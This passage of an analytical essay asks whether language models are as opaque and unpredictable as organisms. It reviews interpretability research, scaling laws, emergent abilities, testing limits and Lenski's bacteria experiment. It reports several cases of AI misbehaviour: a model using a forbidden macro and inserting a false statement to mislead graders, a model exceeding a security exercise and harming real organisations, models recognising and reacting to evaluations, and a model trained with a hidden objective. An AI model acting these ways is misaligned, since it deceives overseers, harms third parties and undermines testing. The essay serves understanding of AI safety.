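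The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The other linked Dallas directly to Austin. To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

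Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only at the end, since it produces one word at a time. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Intervening in the same way at other points in the poem had no effect. In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

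This is hard to reconcile with Newport's claim that models don't plan, at least when they write rhymes. But it doesn't show that models always plan, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

Researchers have to look inside a model to learn how it works, because the model's own explanation can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to find that it ends in 5, and combines them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had learned to give that explanation separately from learning to add.

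Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their successes are a biased sample. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What the features leave out

One reason for the failures is that the replacement model is a poor copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best one against an 18-layer research model, and the two chose the same next word only half the time on prompts where that word was not too easy to guess. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms called error nodes, which make the copy match the model exactly but don't explain how the model works. In one representative graph, features and the words of the prompt supplied about 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, but only 61 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the answer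 avoided the error nodes altogether. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly everything in the graph was error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

Circuit tracing also leaves out how attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, is directed, because it takes as given which words the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three years to choose from. Their graph traced its answer, B, to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the correct year.

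Features have also been disappointing as a practical tool. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features extracted with sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training. The features did worse than a linear probe, a simple formula trained to spot one thing directly in the model's raw activity. But someone building a probe has to know beforehand what to look for, while features let Anthropic's researchers find "rabbit" at a line break without having to guess that it would be there.

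### Finding a hidden objective

For safety, it matters more whether these tools can find something that investigators don't already know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. Reward models are the programs that score answers during training, and the researchers had given this model false documents describing strange biases in them, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, and the fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's parameters or training data.

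This result is encouraging, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model, already knowing the answer. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model replied "Chocolate". The researchers were surprised to find that features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation they examined, even when the biases were irrelevant.

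A newer technique has made the search less dependent on training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn a snapshot of the model's activity into a paragraph of English, and another copy to turn the paragraph back into activity. Each pair is scored on how closely the result matches the original snapshot, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is a perfect match. Their pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. AI agents with this tool were better than agents with other tools at finding the cause of the model's misbehaviour, and could succeed without seeing the training data behind it.

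The tool also helped with a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's paragraphs mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. Soares points out that a misbehaving model has no faulty lines of code to find. Even so, its developers can sometimes trace the cause to the data.

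The paragraphs are unreliable on details. For example, one might name a particular king when the text is only about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the couplet experiment on Opus 4.6 and found the planned "rabbit" again. When they edited the paragraph to say "mouse", turned it back into activity and inserted that into the model, the rhyme changed as intended only about half the time. They advise reading the paragraphs for themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

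Another recent Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activity that, on average across a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and found the pattern for "soccer" in its activity just before it answered. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

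The researchers then divided the model's representation of various concepts into a part that the lens could read, typically 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. When they swapped one concept's readable part for another's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. So a small part of the activity strongly affects what the model can report. But the readable part never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's total activity, and the model can still write fluently when researchers suppress that part.

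Anthropic asked an outside researcher to assess the work. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* finds the evidence from swapping concepts compelling, but notes that the lens identifies what the model is representing without explaining how the model computes it. The lens will also miss concepts with no single entry in the vocabulary, which may include numbers like twenty-two. One reader commented that they had tested the lens on an open model that secretly followed hints, and that the lens didn't clearly beat a method based on counting words.

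In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on work that can help safety soon, such as catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes. One of his reasons is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also quoted in *Media Monitor*, says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the top models. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but it indicates how little he thinks they understand.

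### Models and organisms as things to study

Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology. Evolution is simple in principle but has produced very intricate organisms, and a short training program likewise produces intricate mechanisms. They also found a pattern of connections that is common in living cells, where one thing affects another both directly and through an intermediate. For example, the model's representation of Dallas promotes the answer "Austin" both directly and through its representation of Texas.

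But researchers have better access to a model than biologists have to an animal. A neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain, and by the next trial the mouse has changed. With the couplet, researchers could return to the exact moment before the second line, alter one feature, and have the same model continue from there 500 times. They can measure everything in a model without disturbing it, and if an experiment ruins one copy, they have others.

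Better access hasn't led to better understanding, and biologists have the same problem with a much smaller system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. They still can't use it to predict everything the worm will do. One difficulty is that the map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly. AI researchers know the exact strength of every connection in a model, but they have too many numbers and no reliable way to divide them into meaningful parts.

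Biologists have a big advantage over AI researchers because their subjects stay much the same. What they learn about one mouse's heart applies to other mice and largely to people, because mammals share ancestors. AI companies replace their models every few months, and researchers have to extract the features again each time. They can't count on findings carrying over to the next model, though some do, such as the planning of rhymes, which was found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and again in Opus 4.6.

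Biologists and doctors also work with partial explanations. Biologists can trace sickle-cell disease to a one-letter change in a haemoglobin gene, but they can't tell a person's temperament from their genome. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still can't fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Similarly, researchers have worked out a few mechanisms in language models in detail, but most of the rest is unexplained.

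"Opaque as an organism" is about right as a description of what people know today, but it is misleading about the reason. Models, unlike organisms, are easy to observe, and the difficulty is in interpreting what is observed. Weinstein also goes too far when he says that programmers won't know when a model does something emergent or what it means, because sometimes they do. During tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a shortcut in code) after being told not to, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The tool built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indicated that the line was there to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model had written nothing about misleading anyone. The tools can't yet show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with their method would be only modest evidence that there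 wasn't one, since the method could easily have missed it.

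## Can developers predict what a new model will be able to do?

People can often predict what they can't explain, as anaesthetists do when they estimate how long a dose will keep a patient unconscious. So the gaps in interpretability don't prove the last step of Weinstein's argument, from "complex" to "unpredictable". How far he is right depends on what developers are trying to predict. They can forecast a new model's average error very accurately before they finish training it. They are less good at forecasting its score on a known test, and worst at forecasting which new abilities or habits it will have.

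### Average error

Each time a model predicts the next word fragment, the training program computes a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next in the text. The penalty is 0 if the model gave that fragment a 100 per cent chance, and 2.3 if it gave it a 10 per cent chance. The model's error is the average penalty over a large body of text.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict this error from a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

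error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because language isn't fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure what comes after "My sister is called". The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow.

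| Parameters | Fragments of text | Predicted error | Typical probability given to the right fragment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 14.8% |

Each model in the table takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one above it, and the improvement gets smaller each time. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found problems with the fit in 2024 and published different constants, but their constants give 1.96 instead of 1.91 for the largest model.

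According to its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI closely predicted the model's final error on a body of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Some properties of a complex system can therefore be forecast.

But nobody can tell from a fall in error from 2.13 to 1.91 whether the model can now do long division. So OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and forecast each group separately. Most of the forecasts were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method only works for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no trend to extend.

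Even when earlier models show a trend, the next model can reverse it. One test in the same report had models judge whether somebody had been right to take a bet, given the odds at the time. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse because they tended to judge the bet by its outcome, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

### Sudden abilities

Weinstein told Rogan that AI would do "emergent" things. Researchers have used the word in a narrower sense since Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In one of its dozens of examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

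Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. If the right sum is 1,234, a model that answers 1,235 gets zero, the same as a model whose answer is far off. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, they found steady improvement instead of a jump.

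The same thing happens with tasks that take many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, a mistake at any of them ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
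| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

As accuracy per step rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the ten-step task rises from 11 to 60 per cent. On the fifty-step task, the model seems useless until its accuracy per step is above 0.90. A tester with a hundred such tasks would probably record no successes at 0.85, and would then see the ability appear suddenly a model or two later.

This explains a lot of the jumps, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to, because a small error in predicting accuracy per step becomes a large error over many steps. If they predict 0.95 and the truth is 0.97, they will expect the model to complete a fifty-step task 8 per cent of the time, when it will actually do so 22 per cent of the time. People usually care about the whole task, because a program with even one wrong line may not run.

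Later work has not settled the dispute. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models do no better than guessing on some tests until their average error falls below a threshold, even when scoring gives partial credit. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing results and found that test scores improved predictably with scale in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend.

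Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that chance can also cause jumps in ability. They trained small models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting parameters and other random choices. On some tasks the models split into two groups, one that had the ability and one that didn't. With larger models, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A company that trains a single model at each size would see only a failure followed by a success. If large models behave the same way, then for some abilities developers could predict only the odds that a new model will have them.

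Developers still take the possibility of jumps seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own safety case that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The company had recently seen such a change. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could find a large number of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Part of the reason may be that finding and confirming a serious flaw takes a chain of steps, so small gains in reliability at each step can add up to a large gain on the whole task.

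The next model's improvement looked much less abrupt. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR (2026) couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities because the tasks weren't hard enough. Even so, the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. A model can improve about as much as expected and still do particular things that nobody had seen a model do.

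### The cancer-drug hypothesis

Weinstein and Heying discussed a possible example of this on *DarkHorse* on 23 October 2025. It came from a preprint from Google and Yale University, *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, about a model called Cell2Sentence that learns from gene activity written out as text. The researchers used the model to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a little interferon, a protein that cells use as an alarm signal, was already present. The model picked silmitasertib, which had not been reported to do this. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug had no effect by itself, but combined with a low dose of interferon it increased the display of markers that make cells visible to the immune system by about half. Google said in its announcement that smaller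 models couldn't work out this conditional effect, and that the ability appeared to be emergent.

Weinstein didn't consider this general intelligence and acknowledged that it might be a fluke. If it wasn't, he said, "we are on the foothill of AI creating hypotheses", a prospect that frightened him. The quotation comes from a reply by the philosopher of science V. N. Alexander, which the website OffGuardian seems to have published first.

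Despite its title, Alexander's (2025) reply, *Did AI just Evolve? I don't think so*, hardly discusses evolution in connection with this discovery, and she does not quote Weinstein saying that the model had evolved. She argues that the model found what the researchers told it to find. The drug blocks an enzyme that helps to regulate interferon signalling, so she suspects that the link was already implicit in the literature. She also asks how many of the model's hypotheses the laboratory had to test before one worked.

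That last question is a good one, because if one drug in twenty would pass such a test by luck, a laboratory that tried twenty would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Her first point is weaker. The researchers specified the pattern, but they didn't know which drug fitted it, so they hadn't already made the discovery. Alexander also says that AI will never be truly creative and can't invent novel hypotheses, which is hard to maintain now that models find serious flaws in software that its programmers had missed.

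The team knew it would get a ranking of drugs, so the unexpected drug name has little bearing on whether developers can predict a model's abilities. People use such a model because they can't predict its answer, just as they use a calculator because they don't know the product of two long numbers. Google's remark about the smaller models matters more, because it concerns a kind of reasoning that seemed to appear as models got larger. To judge whether it appeared suddenly, one would want to see how close the smaller models came, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about arithmetic.

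### What tests miss

In 2026 there was a good deal of evidence that testing does not reliably catch a model's new abilities and habits before release, which makes poor forecasts a more serious problem for developers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a standard security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test therefore revealed this behaviour only by allowing it to cause harm. Anthropic had also disclosed that three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Because of such incidents, SiliconANGLE reports, Anthropic raised its estimate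 of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review by METR, agreed with Anthropic as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. That is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would have produced it too. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report.

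METR had much more access for its next review, which dealt with AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had said that this might become a concern once the pace of progress doubled, and that it hadn't yet doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement was more about measurement than forecasting, because Anthropic's staff were already using the models.

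Measurement is harder still when models recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model can suspect a test without acting differently, so Anthropic also looked for signs in the model's internal activity that the suspicion had affected a choice. It found them in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody knows how much to correct the test results.

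Engineered systems can also recognise when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them, though engineers had programmed this behaviour deliberately.

In May 2026, AISI forecast how AI systems were likely to become harder to oversee. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening as forecast, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated.

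### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Weinstein's argument assumes that organisms are the standard example of unpredictability. The longest-running test of that assumption began in February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors, in identical flasks with a little glucose. Every day, his team moves one per cent of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows about a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive an ancestor and let it compete with its descendants.

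Fitness, measured as growth rate in these competitions, rose in all twelve populations, quickly at first and then more slowly. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestors. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski showed in 2013 that average fitness followed a power law, the same type of curve as the scaling laws for language models. By fitting the curve to only the first 20,000 generations, they could accurately predict fitness over the next 30,000 without knowing which mutations would occur.

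One population also gained an ability that no curve would have predicted. The liquid contains citrate, a possible food that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one flask began to live on it, and that population grew several times larger. The other eleven populations never did. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) used the frozen samples to rerun that population's evolution from different points. Bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never acquired the ability, in trials with trillions of cells, but some later ones did. An earlier mutation had apparently made the change possible, but nobody watching the flask at the time could have known that.

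A complex system can be predictable in aggregate and still surprising in its particulars, and Weinstein's third premise is true only of the particulars. Much of his worry still stands, because harm comes from particular abilities rather than from an average error of 1.91. An unexpected ability to break into computers, for example, can hurt many people.

How surprising a new ability seems also depends on how hard people have looked for it. In 2016, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured the use of citrate, and the bacteria evolved the ability to use it in as few as 12 generations. Language models have hidden abilities too. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems, and an OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. The model's parameters had not changed, and anyone who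 had tested it without those words would have concluded that it was bad at arithmetic.
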